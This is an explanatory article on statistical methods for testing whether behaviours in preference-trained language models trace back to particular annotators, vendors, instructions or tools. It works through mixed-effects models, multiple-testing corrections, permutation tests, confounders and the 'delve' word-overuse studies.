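A bias that annotators share can raise their agreement with one another. When Ziegler and colleagues checked the quality of their Reddit labels, two annotators picked the same summary out of four 46% of the time, while an annotator and a researcher did so 38% of the time. Two researchers agreed 61% of the time, and chance would give 25%. When judging positive tone, annotators agreed with the researchers more often (44%) than with one another (38%). The margins of error are up to five points, so the comparison is only suggestive, but we would expect this pattern if the annotators shared a shortcut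 for judging summaries and were merely inconsistent about tone.

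## Testing whether the behaviour correlates with annotator identity

When a behaviour grows during preference training and the labels favour it, an investigator with annotator IDs can estimate how strongly each annotator's choices favour the behaviour and how much these estimates vary. If they hardly vary, the bias is shared. The main risk is blaming annotators for chance variation, since a few of several hundred will look unusual even if they all have the same preferences.

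### From a feature to an estimate for each annotator

The investigator first picks a feature that expresses the behaviour and scores both responses in every pair for it. The feature difference is response A's score minus response B's. For padding, a word count is enough. The person or model that scores flattery should not see which response the annotator chose. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to pick the response in each pair that showed more of a trait, such as verbosity or confidence.

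The simplest estimate is the percentage of pairs in which an annotator chose the response with more of the feature. It can mislead, because the longer response may also have been the better one in the pairs that this annotator received. A mixed-effects logistic model tries to separate the two influences. For annotator a and responses A and B,

logit P(A chosen) = quality difference + (b + u_a) × feature difference,

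where logit means the log-odds. The quality difference is how much better A is than B apart from the feature. The shared bias b is the weight that annotators give the feature on average, and the annotator effect u_a is how much more or less weight annotator a gives it. Suppose two responses are equally good and A is one unit longer. If b is 0.2, an average annotator chooses A 55% of the time, and an annotator with a u_a of 0.55 chooses it 68% of the time.

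The model is "mixed" because it treats b as one fixed number and the annotator effects as random draws from a distribution centred on zero. For a diagnosis, the standard deviation of that distribution matters most. If b is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.05, nearly all annotators would choose the longer of two equally good responses between 52 and 57% of the time, so the bias is shared. With the same b and a standard deviation of 0.8, their rates would range from about 20% to 86%, so the bias would depend heavily on the annotator.

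Researchers used models of this kind on human judgements of text before applying them to AI judges. *Natural Language Inference with Mixed Effects* (2020) gave each annotator a random intercept, which represents a lean towards certain answers whatever the text. An intercept alone would miss an annotator effect, because the effect is a difference in how a feature influences annotators' choices. Modelling that difference requires a random slope, as in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022), which let participants differ both in how highly they rated statements and in how much they preferred one model's statements to another's. An annotator intercept is still worth including for preference data, because it captures the habit of choosing the response on the left.

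The same structure works when the annotators are AI models. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) fitted such a model to 211,872 judgements to study whether AI judges overrate their own outputs. The fitted model had one set of intercepts for the judges and another for the test items, so that a lenient judge or a hard item would not be mistaken for self-preference.

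### Why annotators need to judge the same pairs

We can compare two annotators who judged the same pairs even though we don't observe the quality difference directly. For pairs with a quality difference of q and a feature difference of 1, annotator 1's log-odds of choosing A are q + b + u_1, and annotator 2's are q + b + u_2. Subtracting the second from the first leaves u_1 − u_2, whatever q is. If annotator 3 shares pairs with annotator 2 but not with annotator 1, the same subtraction for annotators 2 and 3 gives u_2 − u_3, and adding the two differences gives u_1 − u_3.

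*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026), a paper on correcting DPO for annotator bias, proves the general result for a feature that a response either has or lacks. If chains of shared pairs link all the annotators, and the responses in those pairs differ in the feature, the votes determine every difference between annotators. Annotators who aren't linked by such a chain can't be compared. For example, if one vendor's team judges only medical prompts and another's judges only programming prompts, a difference between the teams could just as well be a difference in how useful long answers are in the two fields.

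The same proof shows that votes alone cannot determine the shared bias, b. If a constant is added to the quality of every response that has the feature and subtracted from b, every predicted vote stays the same. Statistical software will still report a value for b, but that value depends on an assumption about quality, such as that longer and shorter responses are equally good on average. To find out whether annotators in general overvalue length, the investigator needs evidence from outside the votes, such as counterfactual pairs that differ in little besides length.

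Few public datasets have both annotator IDs and overlapping assignments. The most useful is MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons, each judged by four of its 227 annotators. Two of the four were ordinary crowd workers and two were experts, whom *ResponseRank* (2025) describes as holding a graduate degree in the relevant field. About 26% of the judgements are ties. Removing them leaves 30,847, or an average of about 136 per annotator and three per comparison.

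Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tried two other well-known datasets and could use neither. PRISM assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people judge the same item, and the published HelpSteer2 has no annotator identities. Individual votes without IDs are enough to measure how often annotators disagree, but not whether the same people take the same side each time. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), for example, could report only that annotators diverged on 24% of HelpSteer2's pairs, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference.

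### Correcting for small samples

An annotator who has judged only a few pairs can have an extreme rate by luck. The mixed-effects model deals with this through shrinkage, which means pulling each annotator's estimate towards the average by an amount that depends on how much evidence there is. In log-odds, the model keeps roughly this fraction of the annotator's observed distance from the average:

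spread² / (spread² + standard error²).

Here three annotators each chose the longer response in 68% of their pairs, against an average of 55%:

| Pairs judged | Estimated rate if the spread is 0.3 | Estimated rate if the spread is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 59% | 56% |
| 150 | 65% | 58% |
| 1,500 | 68% | 65% |

The model also estimates the spread between annotators from the data. If the annotators' observed rates vary no more than sampling error would predict, the estimated spread is close to zero and the model pulls every annotator's estimated rate to the average. With 136 pairs each and a true rate of 55% for all annotators, chance alone would give the observed rates a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation were 8 points, the real differences between annotators would have a standard deviation of about 6.7 points, since √(8² − 4.3²) ≈ 6.7.

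Shrinkage can hide a single extreme annotator, because the usual model assumes that annotator effects are normally distributed, and one outlier in a uniform pool fits that assumption badly. Suppose 199 annotators choose the more flattering response half the time and one chooses it 90% of the time over 150 pairs. Because nearly all the annotators are alike, the model would estimate a small spread and shrink the outlier's rate from 90% to roughly 63%. Without shrinkage, that rate would be almost ten standard errors from the others. Shrunken estimates are better for ranking annotators and measuring the spread, but a search for individual outliers should also use the raw counts.

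Collecting judgements from more people also helps in a way that collecting more from the same people cannot, because the spread between people depends on who is in the pool. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* gives a related theoretical result. It represents each person's taste as a weighted sum of general features, and its bound on a reward model's error depends on both the number of raters and the number of examples.

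Subsampling reduces the number of judgements per annotator. To imitate typical data collection, *ResponseRank* keeps one of the four judgements on each MultiPref comparison, which leaves an average of about 32 non-tied judgements per annotator. It warns that choosing comparisons uniformly at random could leave some annotators with only one.

### One suspect among 200

Suppose a dataset has 200 annotators. One of them has judged 150 pairs and chose the longer response in 68% of them, against 55% overall. If this annotator were no different from the rest, their rate would have a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45 / 150), or 4.06 percentage points. The observed rate is 13 points above the average, so

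z = 13 / 4.06 = 3.2.

This would be strong evidence if the investigator had reason to suspect this annotator beforehand, because a z-score of 3.2 or more in either direction arises by chance about once in 700 tests. But the investigator found this annotator by looking through 200 people. If all 200 had the same taste, about ten would pass the usual 5% threshold, and the chance that at least one would reach 3.2 is about 24%.

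The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 200 tests, each annotator has to pass a threshold of 0.025%, which requires a z-score of about 3.7, and the suspect falls short. Checking ten features for each annotator would make 2,000 tests and raise the requirement to about 4.2, so it is better to choose the feature before looking at individuals. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected proportion of false accusations among the people it flags. The suspect would still fall short if nobody else stood out, because the procedure's threshold for a single finding equals Bonferroni's. If ten annotators stood out, each would need a z-score of only about 3.0.

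An annotator who misses the threshold may still be the source of the behaviour. If their true rate is 68%, the z-score would reach 3.7 after about 200 pairs. A better check is to test only new judgements from the same person. This test concerns one named annotator and one feature, so the ordinary threshold of 1.96 applies, and 100 new pairs at 68% would give a z-score of 2.6.

The calculation also assumes that the 150 pairs are independent. If they came from 25 rankings of four responses each, as they might in a project like InstructGPT, the real z-score would be lower than 3.2.

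Testing a vendor or hiring cohort involves fewer comparisons and far more data per comparison. Suppose one vendor supplied 50 of the annotators, with 150 pairs each, and they chose the longer response 58% of the time on average. A typical member of that team is three points above the overall average, which is well within chance for one person. Over 7,500 pairs, the same three points give a z-score of 5.2. That figure exaggerates the evidence because it treats the pairs as independent, when they come from only 50 people. If annotators in general differ with a standard deviation of five points, the z-score drops to 3.3. Adding a vendor term to the mixed-effects model, alongside the term for each annotator, corrects for this.

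### Shuffling the annotator IDs

A permutation test avoids most of the assumptions about independence and the shape of distributions that the formulas above rely on. Suppose three of the four annotators who judged a pair chose the longer response and one chose the shorter. If identity is irrelevant, each of the four was equally likely to have cast the odd vote. The investigator therefore shuffles the four IDs among the four votes, does the same for every other pair, and recalculates each annotator's rate. Repeating this several thousand times shows how much the rates vary when identity has no connection with choice.

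Shuffling preserves each pair's votes and each annotator's set of pairs, so differences in response quality, heavy workloads and unusual sets of prompts cannot create a false effect. If the rates vary more between annotators in the real data than in 95% of the shuffled datasets, identity matters. To look for individuals, the investigator records the largest z-score in each shuffled dataset and checks whether the suspect's z-score exceeds 95% of these. This accounts for the number of annotators without a separate Bonferroni correction.

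*Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test on real annotators, though not on preference pairs. Four people had labelled the same sentence pairs and explained each decision in writing. The researchers shuffled the four identities within each item 5,000 times. Annotators differed substantially more in features such as explanation length and the use of negation in the real data than in the shuffled data, so the differences were not just due to chance.

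When each pair has only one judgement, the investigator has to shuffle annotator IDs among comparable pairs instead, such as pairs from the same week with the same type of prompt, the same response models and a similar gap in length. The looser the matching, the more a positive result may reflect differences in the work annotators received, which need a separate analysis. To test a whole group, the investigator should move entire annotators between groups, because shuffling single votes would treat one person's many judgements as if they came from many people. *GRASP* (2023) uses permutation tests for groups of raters, comparing agreement within a group to agreement with outsiders.

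### What researchers have found about MultiPref's annotators

Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowd workers agreed with each other. The experts and crowd workers chose opposite winners in 9.2% of them. Over the whole dataset, the two experts on a comparison gave different answers 50.1% of the time, counting ties as an answer. Jha concludes that annotators of the same type do vary, contrary to MultiPref's assumption.

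Neither figure establishes a difference in taste, because inconsistent annotators disagree even if their tastes are the same. Suppose four identical annotators each pick the better response 80% of the time, independently at random. If we arbitrarily call two of them experts, both groups will be internally unanimous on 46% of pairs, and they will name opposite winners on 11% of those. To show that the groups differ in taste, we need evidence that experts lean in a consistent direction.

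Findeis and colleagues measure a trait's strength, which is in effect the percentage of comparisons in which annotators chose the response with more of the trait, minus the percentage in which they chose the one with less. They split the two judgements per comparison from each type of annotator into two sets, which shows how much the results vary within a type.

| Trait | Experts (two sets) | Crowd workers (two sets) | GPT-4 Turbo |
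|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30, 0.32 | 0.37, 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22, 0.23 | 0.25, 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More formal language | 0.10, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.13 | 0.17 |

Sets from the same type of annotator differ by at most 0.02, while on verbosity the experts and crowd workers differ by at least 0.05. Both types judged the same comparisons, so the prompts cannot explain the gap. Still, both types share most of the preference for verbosity. The average over the four human sets is 0.34, and the experts' average is 0.31, so discarding every crowd worker's judgement would reduce the preference by only about a tenth. The researchers also stress that these are correlations. Annotators may have chosen verbose responses for their content rather than their verbosity.

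Ferrara and colleagues examined response length across the whole pool. They called a response long if it had at least 1.5 times as many words as its partner, and 58.7% of the judgements included such a response. In those judgements, annotators chose the long response 73% of the time. Other thresholds, from 1.25 to 3 times, gave similar preferences in log-odds.

These comparisons cover annotator types and the pool as a whole, so they don't show how much individuals differ. MultiPref could reveal an extreme individual but probably not a moderate one. The average annotator has about 80 judgements in which one response is clearly longer, so chance alone would give individual rates a standard deviation of about five points around the 73% average. With 227 people to test, someone would have to be roughly 18 points from that average to stand out after a Bonferroni correction.

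In *BA-DPO*, giving each annotator a separate bias parameter during training removed 17% of the extra length that DPO had added, and doing the same with randomly assigned IDs removed 16%. *BA-DPO* attributes the poor result in both runs to how slowly hundreds of separate parameters learn the bias that everyone shares. The comparison tests a training method, and its results would look similar whether or not MultiPref's annotators differed, so it doesn't show that they are all alike.

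An investigator who compares every annotator with an AI judge doesn't have to choose a peer group, but Jha's results give reason not to treat the judge as neutral. On comparisons where a judge gave the same verdict in both display orders, three open-weight models agreed with the crowd workers' majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points, so the experts would look like the deviant group if compared with any of these judges.

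### Predicting choices from identity

Another way to test for an annotator effect is to see whether a model predicts the labels better when it knows who supplied them. The approach predates preference training of language models. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, applied it to three datasets in which crowd workers had written questions or sentences. They worried that models were learning the habits of a few prolific writers. Their first test added the annotator's ID to the input of BERT, a language model of the time:

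| Dataset | Annotators | Accuracy without ID | Accuracy with ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance (p = 0.12), but the other two gains are statistically significant. In the second test, BERT had to recognise the five most productive annotators from their examples alone. It did this well on CommonsenseQA, scoring between 0.76 and 0.91 out of 1, but poorly on MNLI, scoring below 0.5.

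The third test held out all the examples by certain annotators and trained on the rest. On OpenBookQA, accuracy on five unseen annotators was up to 23 points lower than on a random sample of the same size. Those annotators might have written harder questions, so Geva and colleagues tested the most productive annotators further by moving 10 to 30% of the held-out person's examples into the training set and removing the same number of others. Accuracy should then rise if the model had been unfamiliar with the annotator's habits, but not if the questions were harder. It rose quickly by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which suggests that habits were the cause there, but barely changed on MNLI.

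Preference annotators choose between responses that somebody else wrote, which changes how to interpret the tests. The first test carries over well, with the model predicting the annotator's choice. The second can mislead, because a model can guess the annotator from the prompt and the two responses by learning who receives which work, without learning anything about what each annotator prefers. To measure those preferences, the investigator can fit the mixed-effects model with and without the annotator effects and compare how well each version predicts votes on unseen pairs.

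Ferrara and colleagues made this comparison with 60 simulated annotators whose biases they had set. The annotators judged responses that ended in a signature, and some favoured names that readers associate with a particular race while others disfavoured them. On unseen pairs that differed in this respect, a single shared bias predicted 65% of the votes and individual biases predicted 75%, the same share as the true biases. For the 20 annotators who leaned against the majority, the shared bias did no better than chance. The estimated biases correlated with the true ones at 0.98. The conditions were favourable because there were over 400 judgements per annotator and the researchers generated the votes from the same formula they then fitted.

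Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) studied real annotators in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, using features that their method had discovered automatically in Community Alignment, a dataset of human preferences. They learned individual weights for these features from just a few examples per annotator, which improved predictions of the same people's later choices. This is evidence that annotators' preferences differ in stable ways, but it doesn't show that any one annotator caused a particular behaviour in a trained model.

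The amount of data this test needs depends on how strongly each judgement reflects the person who made it. In the study by Chen and colleagues, a classifier given a single labelled explanation identified which of the four annotators had written it 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. When given the average of 50 explanations by the same person, it was right 96.4% of the time. A preference vote carries much less information than a written explanation, so we should expect to need more votes than explanations. For the same reason, an annotator effect that is obvious over hundreds of pairs may be useless for deciding whether any one pair is biased.

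### Share, rate and difference from peers

After finding the pairs that reward the unwanted behaviour, an investigator can sort them by annotator in several ways, which can point to different people. In an invented example, annotators judged 20,000 pairs in which one response was flattering, and they chose the flattering response 11,000 times.

| | Annotator P | Annotator Q | Annotator R |
|---|---|---|---|
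| Pairs judged | 4,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Flattering responses chosen | 2,200 | 160 | 120 |
| Share of all flattering choices | 20% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Rate of choosing flattery | 55% | 80% | 60% |
| Peers' rate on the same pairs | 55% | 80% | 40% |
| Difference from peers | 0 | 0 | +20 points |

The share shows which annotators the unwanted choices came from. P made a fifth of them, but only because P did a fifth of the work. Discarding P's judgements would remove 4,000 pairs and leave the pooled rate at 55%.

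The rate describes the labels an annotator added to the dataset. Q's labels heavily favour flattery, so they may deserve attention. But everyone else who saw the same pairs made the same choices, so the explanation probably lies in the pairs rather than in Q. Perhaps the flattering responses were also more accurate.

Only the difference from peers measures an annotator effect, and R differs most from peers, despite having the smallest share and a lower rate than Q. R's effect on the dataset is still small. Replacing R's choices with those of peers would change 40 of 20,000 labels and lower the pooled rate by 0.2 percentage points. Explaining a clear change in the model would require either many annotators like R or one who had judged far more pairs.

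## Separating the annotator's effect from the task, instructions and tools

An annotator or a team can differ clearly from everyone else without having unusual preferences. They may have received different prompts, followed different instructions or used a tool that influenced their choices. Comparing annotators on the same pairs rules out differences in the prompts and responses, but not in the instructions or tools, and many datasets have too few shared pairs for the comparison. A larger sample doesn't separate these causes from the annotators' preferences, because the differences they produce are real and repeatable.

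### Two groups that behave identically

Suppose two groups of annotators each choose the flattering response in 70% of advice pairs and 40% of coding pairs. Advice makes up 80% of group 1's work and 20% of group 2's.

| | Advice pairs | Coding pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 560 of 800 (70%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 640 of 1,000 (64%) |
| Group 2 | 140 of 200 (70%) | 320 of 800 (40%) | 460 of 1,000 (46%) |

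The overall rates differ by 18 percentage points (z ≈ 8). This difference would remain significant after any correction for multiple testing, even though the groups differ only in the work they received.

Discarding group 1's judgements would lower the pooled rate from 55% to 46%, which the developer might mistake for a success. The finished model would still flatter users who ask for advice, because a reward model scores a response in the context of its prompt, and both groups choose flattery 70% of the time on advice prompts.

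The mix of work can even reverse a difference between groups, a reversal statisticians call Simpson's paradox. If group 1 chose flattery in only 65% of advice pairs and 35% of coding pairs, its overall rate would be 59%. That would be 13 points higher than group 2's overall rate, even though group 1's rate is five points lower on both types of prompt.

### Comparing like with like

The easiest remedy is to stratify: compare the groups within each prompt type, then average the results using the same weights for both groups. Weighting the prompt types equally gives 55% for both groups in the table. The equivalent in the mixed-effects model is to let the shared bias differ between prompt types. Stratification works only where both groups have judged some pairs of each type, and it removes only the differences that the categories capture. If "advice" covers both tax questions and break-ups, one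 group may still have received more of the break-ups.

A stronger check is to assign a sample of pairs at random to annotators from both groups, mixed in with their normal work so that they don't treat the pairs as a test. Any remaining difference cannot come from the prompts or responses. Detecting a ten-point difference four times out of five, at the usual 5% threshold, requires about 390 independent judgements per group, and a five-point difference requires about 1,550. If the groups also have different instructions, the developer needs to randomise those too, by giving half of each group the other group's instructions.

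When instructions have already changed, the investigator can compare annotators' choices before and after the change. Suppose new guidelines ask annotators to reward a warm tone. One team adopts them in March, and its rate of choosing flattering responses rises from 50% to 62%. Another team keeps the old guidelines, and its rate rises from 49% to 53%, perhaps because a new model began writing some of the responses that month. The estimated effect of the guidelines is the difference between the two rises, or eight percentage points. This estimate assumes that both teams' rates would have changed by the same amount without the new guidelines. The comparison should include only annotators who worked in both periods, since new hires could also shift the rate.

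| Possible confounder | How it can imitate an annotator effect | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt type | one group judges more of the prompts on which everyone favours the behaviour | compare the groups within each prompt type |
| Language | a feature such as length or politeness measures differently across languages | compare within a language; give bilingual annotators translations of the same pairs |
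| Models that wrote the responses | one group sees more responses from a model that flatters skilfully | compare choices within the same pair of models, or leave out one model's responses at a time |
| Instruction version | one group's guidelines reward the behaviour | compare before and after a change, alongside a team whose guidelines stayed the same |
| Interface and response order | the flattering response appears more often on the side that annotators tend to click | randomise the order and compare the two positions |
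| Time and fatigue | one group meets a certain type of prompt late in its shift | shuffle the order of tasks; repeat some pairs early and late |
| Vendor | the vendor trains its staff to answer in a certain way | send both vendors the same pairs with the same instructions |
| Annotators who use AI to answer | the choices reflect a model's preferences | test whether annotators agree with one another beyond what the AI's answers predict |

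### Several confounders at once in HelpSteer3

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, describe a public dataset in which many of these confounders change together. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions compared responses from 17 models on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). NVIDIA used two vendors:

| Subset | Samples | Vendor | Source of prompts | Instructions beyond the standard guidelines |
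|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | Scale AI | WildChat | none |
| STEM | 4,918 | Scale AI | WildChat | none |
| Code | 8,857 | Scale AI | ShareGPT | check the comments in the code and its style |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Translated | ShareGPT | penalise replies in the wrong language |

The General, STEM and Code labels cluster around −2 and +2, meaning that annotators usually called one response "better". The Multilingual labels cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or not, to give firmer verdicts. They also suggest that the multilingual prompts, which came from ShareGPT, may have been easier. ShareGPT's conversations with ChatGPT date from before April 2023. Models were weaker then, and users may have asked simpler questions in other languages, so the two responses may have differed less in quality.

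The Code subset helps to separate these explanations because it has Scale AI's annotators and ShareGPT's prompts. Its labels look like those of the other Scale AI subsets, which favours the vendor explanation. But HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier dataset that also used ShareGPT prompts, has a peak near zero, which favours the prompt explanation. Coding questions may also produce clearer winners than other questions from the same source. Stratifying the published data can't settle the matter, because Translated labelled none of the English subsets and Scale AI labelled none of the multilingual one. Settling it would require pairs that both vendors had judged under the same instructions.

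The extra instructions could mislead an investigator more directly. If a model trained on this data became unusually strict about replying in the language of the prompt, the investigator would trace the behaviour to Translated's annotators, who favoured such replies because their guidelines told them to. Replacing them with another vendor's staff under the same guidelines would probably leave the behaviour in place.

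Language can also distort comparisons of response length. Multilingual responses average 1,157 characters, compared with 1,734 in the General subset, and Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to scripts such as Chinese and Korean, which need fewer characters. A preference for an extra 200 characters therefore means something different in Chinese than in English, so it is safer to measure length relative to the other response in the pair.

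How strongly a vendor's annotators state their preferences also affects how much of their work is used to train the reward model. For each sample, the developers averaged the three judgements that agreed most and rounded the result. They excluded samples that rounded to zero from reward model training. Annotators who often hedge will produce more zeros, so their preferences will have less influence even if they are as consistent as other annotators.

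### Biases that begin in the instructions

Instructions can shape annotators' work even when they contain no request for the behaviour, because people imitate the examples. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) studied 14 language-understanding benchmarks with questions or other test items written by crowd workers. They found the most common word pattern in the examples in each set of instructions, then searched for it in what the workers wrote.

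On average, the dominant pattern appeared in about 73% of the instruction examples and 61% of the collected items. In QUOREF, a benchmark about working out whom or what a passage refers to, workers amplified the pattern: 36% of the instruction examples asked for a name with wording such as "What is the name", compared with close to 60% of the collected data.

Annotators may share a wording because the task calls for it or because the examples in their instructions used it. In MC-TACO, a benchmark on time, 88% of the questions about duration used "how long", as had all the examples. Parmar and colleagues argue that the task doesn't require this wording, since a question about how long an event lasts can take many forms. The best evidence that the instructions caused the pattern is their comparison, for MC-TACO and QUOREF, of workers who had seen examples with workers who had not. The dominant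 pattern was much rarer without examples.

Preference annotators choose between finished responses, so they can't copy wording in this way, but they could still learn a cue from the examples. If the preferred response is the longer one in eight of a guideline's ten examples, annotators may conclude that length matters, although no rule mentions it. Parmar and colleagues did not test this, but a developer can by giving a random half of the annotators a version of the guideline in which the preferred responses are shorter.

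An instruction that all annotators read tends to bias them in the same way, so it doesn't explain why two annotators differ unless they interpret it differently. Instructions become a confounder when groups of annotators work from different versions, for example when a developer revises the guidelines between hiring cohorts.

### Screens, sessions and suggested answers

The effect of response order depends on whether the developer randomised it. An annotator who is indifferent to flattery but clicks the left-hand response 60% of the time will choose the flattering response 60% of the time if it is always on the left, but 50% of the time if it is on the left in half the pairs. Averaging the annotator's rates of choosing the flattering response when it is on the left and when it is on the right removes most of this bias, even if it appeared more often on one side.

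In HelpSteer3 the average label is close to zero in every subset, so position bias is low. The Code subset leans slightly towards the first response, with an average of −0.13 on a scale from −3 to +3. With 8,857 samples the standard error is about 0.02, so the lean is unlikely to be due to chance. Wang and colleagues note that such small biases could come from annotators, or from some models having supplied the first response more often than others. Annotators' habit of favouring the first response can therefore have the same effect on the average label as a difference in quality between models.

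Time is harder to handle. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that common models of raters treat each person's strictness and consistency as independent of the order in which they rate things. An annotator who, after three hours of work, starts choosing the longer response without reading it violates that assumption, and their average rate of choosing longer responses will depend on how long their sessions are.

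Repeating pairs within a session can reveal whether fatigue or practice affects annotators' choices, although people are also inconsistent without either. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, reports a study in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. The investigator should therefore look at the direction of the changes. Suppose annotators judge 200 pairs both early and late in their sessions and change their minds on 50. If the changes are random, about 25 should be towards the longer response. If 35 are, the z-score is 2.8, and fatigue or practice has probably changed what the annotators reward.

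Some annotation tools show a model's suggested answer for the annotator to accept or correct. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested the effect of such suggestions in a pre-registered experiment with 410 crowd workers and more than 7,000 annotations on subjective tasks. The suggestions did not make the workers faster, but they made them more confident and moved the distribution of their labels towards the model's. If one vendor's tool offers suggestions and another's doesn't, the first vendor's annotators will appear to share a preference that came from the tool. Turning the suggestions off for a random share of the tasks would reveal the tool's effect.

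### Annotators who let a model answer

Annotators can also consult a model without permission. HelpSteer3's rules prohibited this, but a choice between two responses contains no prose to check for signs of AI writing. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that uses only the choices. The developer has a popular model answer the same questions, then measures how well an annotator agrees with other annotators within each group of questions that the model gave the same answer to.

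Suppose the model picks the flattering response in 100 pairs, and honest annotators pick it in 60% of those. Two honest annotators might agree on a given pair 70% of the time, because they notice some of the same merits and faults. One's answer on one pair would match the other's answer on a different pair only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). An honest annotator's score is the difference, 18 percentage points. Someone who copies the model always picks the flattering response, so they match an honest colleague 60% of the time whether the pairs are the same or different, and their score is zero.

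Ordinary agreement rates can't reveal that annotators are copying a language model, because two people who copy the same model agree perfectly. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets of subjective labels and five types of language model. After accounting for the developer's own sample from a model, they found that human answers were usually more strongly related to one another than separate samples from that model were. The test needs this to be true to catch people who copy a model or answer at random on some questions. It is less reliable at catching someone who forms their own view and then adjusts it to the model's. The experiments used simulated cheating annotators, so the results don't show how common cheating is among real ones.

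If an annotator pastes every pair into a chatbot and copies its choices, the correlation between that annotator and labels that favour flattery may be real, but the bias comes from the chatbot. Removing those labels may help. Other annotators who use the same chatbot will show the same bias, though, and hiring a replacement won't prevent it from returning.

### Did annotators teach ChatGPT to say "delve"?

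ChatGPT used the word "delve" far more often than human writers did. In the best-known attempt to trace such a habit to annotators in particular countries, the journalist Alex Hern suggested in 2024 that the word might be more common in the English of the people who supplied the feedback, such as Nigerian English. This would explain the habit only if the annotators came from such places, favoured responses containing the word more than other people would, and judged enough pairs to affect the model.

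In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscores", that had become much more common in biomedical abstracts since 2020 and that ChatGPT-3.5 overused. They then searched the International Corpus of English, which has separate collections for different national varieties. The words were not especially common in any of them, which counts against the explanation that the overuse comes from annotators' dialect. This check is weak because most of the collections contain only about a million words, so a rare word may occur just a few times in each.

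Their experiment tested whether people prefer text that contains the words. They recruited 201 participants from India through the platform Prolific, because public information about the real annotators was limited. For each test pair, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote two abstracts for the same paper, one with at least three of the 21 words and one with none. In half of the 30 test pairs, "delve" appeared in the first sentence of the version with the words. As a baseline, each participant also judged pairs in which neither abstract contained the words. After exclusions, 607 judgements of the test pairs remained.

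The participants slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could have been chance (p = 0.174). When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they preferred the version without the words about eight percentage points more often than chance (p = 0.023). They showed no significant preference on the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had already learned to associate "delve" with AI. They also think that forcing the words into abstracts made some of them worse, so the experiment may have missed a mild preference for the words.

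Juzek and Ward (2025) used a better method to produce the pairs in their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 and scored each word by how much more often the instruction-tuned version used it. "Nuanced", for example, rose from 0.6 to 51 occurrences per million words. They generated 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts and chose 30 pairs that were similar in length but had very different scores. They discarded any version containing one of the 21 words from the first study, including "delve", because of the public reaction against those words.

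The 400 recruits came from countries in the Global South where English is an official or common language, and 90% were from Africa. Almost half failed the attention or speed checks or completed too few items. In the 4,039 judgements that remained, participants chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

A preference as small as 52.4% could matter, because in the Bradley-Terry model it corresponds to a reward gap of 0.096, which would multiply the odds by about seven at β = 0.05. But the evidence for this preference is weaker than the reported significance (p < 0.01) implies, because that test treats the 4,039 judgements as independent when they came from roughly 210 people and 30 pairs. The study's mixed-effects model, which accounts for participants and pairs, also estimates 52.4%. Its reported z-score of 33 measures the distance from zero rather than from 50%,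 which would mean no preference. Dividing the estimate by that z-score gives a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%.

Even if the preference is real, the experiment doesn't link it to a region, because there was no comparison group from Europe or North America, whose members might have made the same choices. Juzek and Ward leave open whether age, location, dialect or the task explains the result, since anyone who skims unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. The comparison of Llama versions also doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because the instruction-tuned version had been through supervised fine-tuning as well.

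The first study found that participants avoided "delve", and the second excluded the word. Neither studied the people who trained ChatGPT, so the claim that those annotators caused its frequent use of the word is still a conjecture. To test it, a developer would need to compare its own annotators' choices on the same pairs of responses, grouped by country, and check whether the word became more frequent during preference training.

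### From a group average to an individual

Suppose such a comparison found that, on the same pairs, annotators from one country choose flattering responses 55% of the time and those from another 50%. If individuals within each country vary with a standard deviation of ten percentage points, a random annotator from the first country will favour flattery more than a random one from the second only about 64% of the time. Someone who used nationality to decide which of the two was more biased would be wrong in more than a third of cases.

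Inferring a person's preferences from their group's average is called the ecological fallacy. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (*The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, 2023) tested how much demographic groups help predict individual judgements of toxic content. When they added components for each group to a model that already learned from individual annotators, its predictions did not improve significantly.

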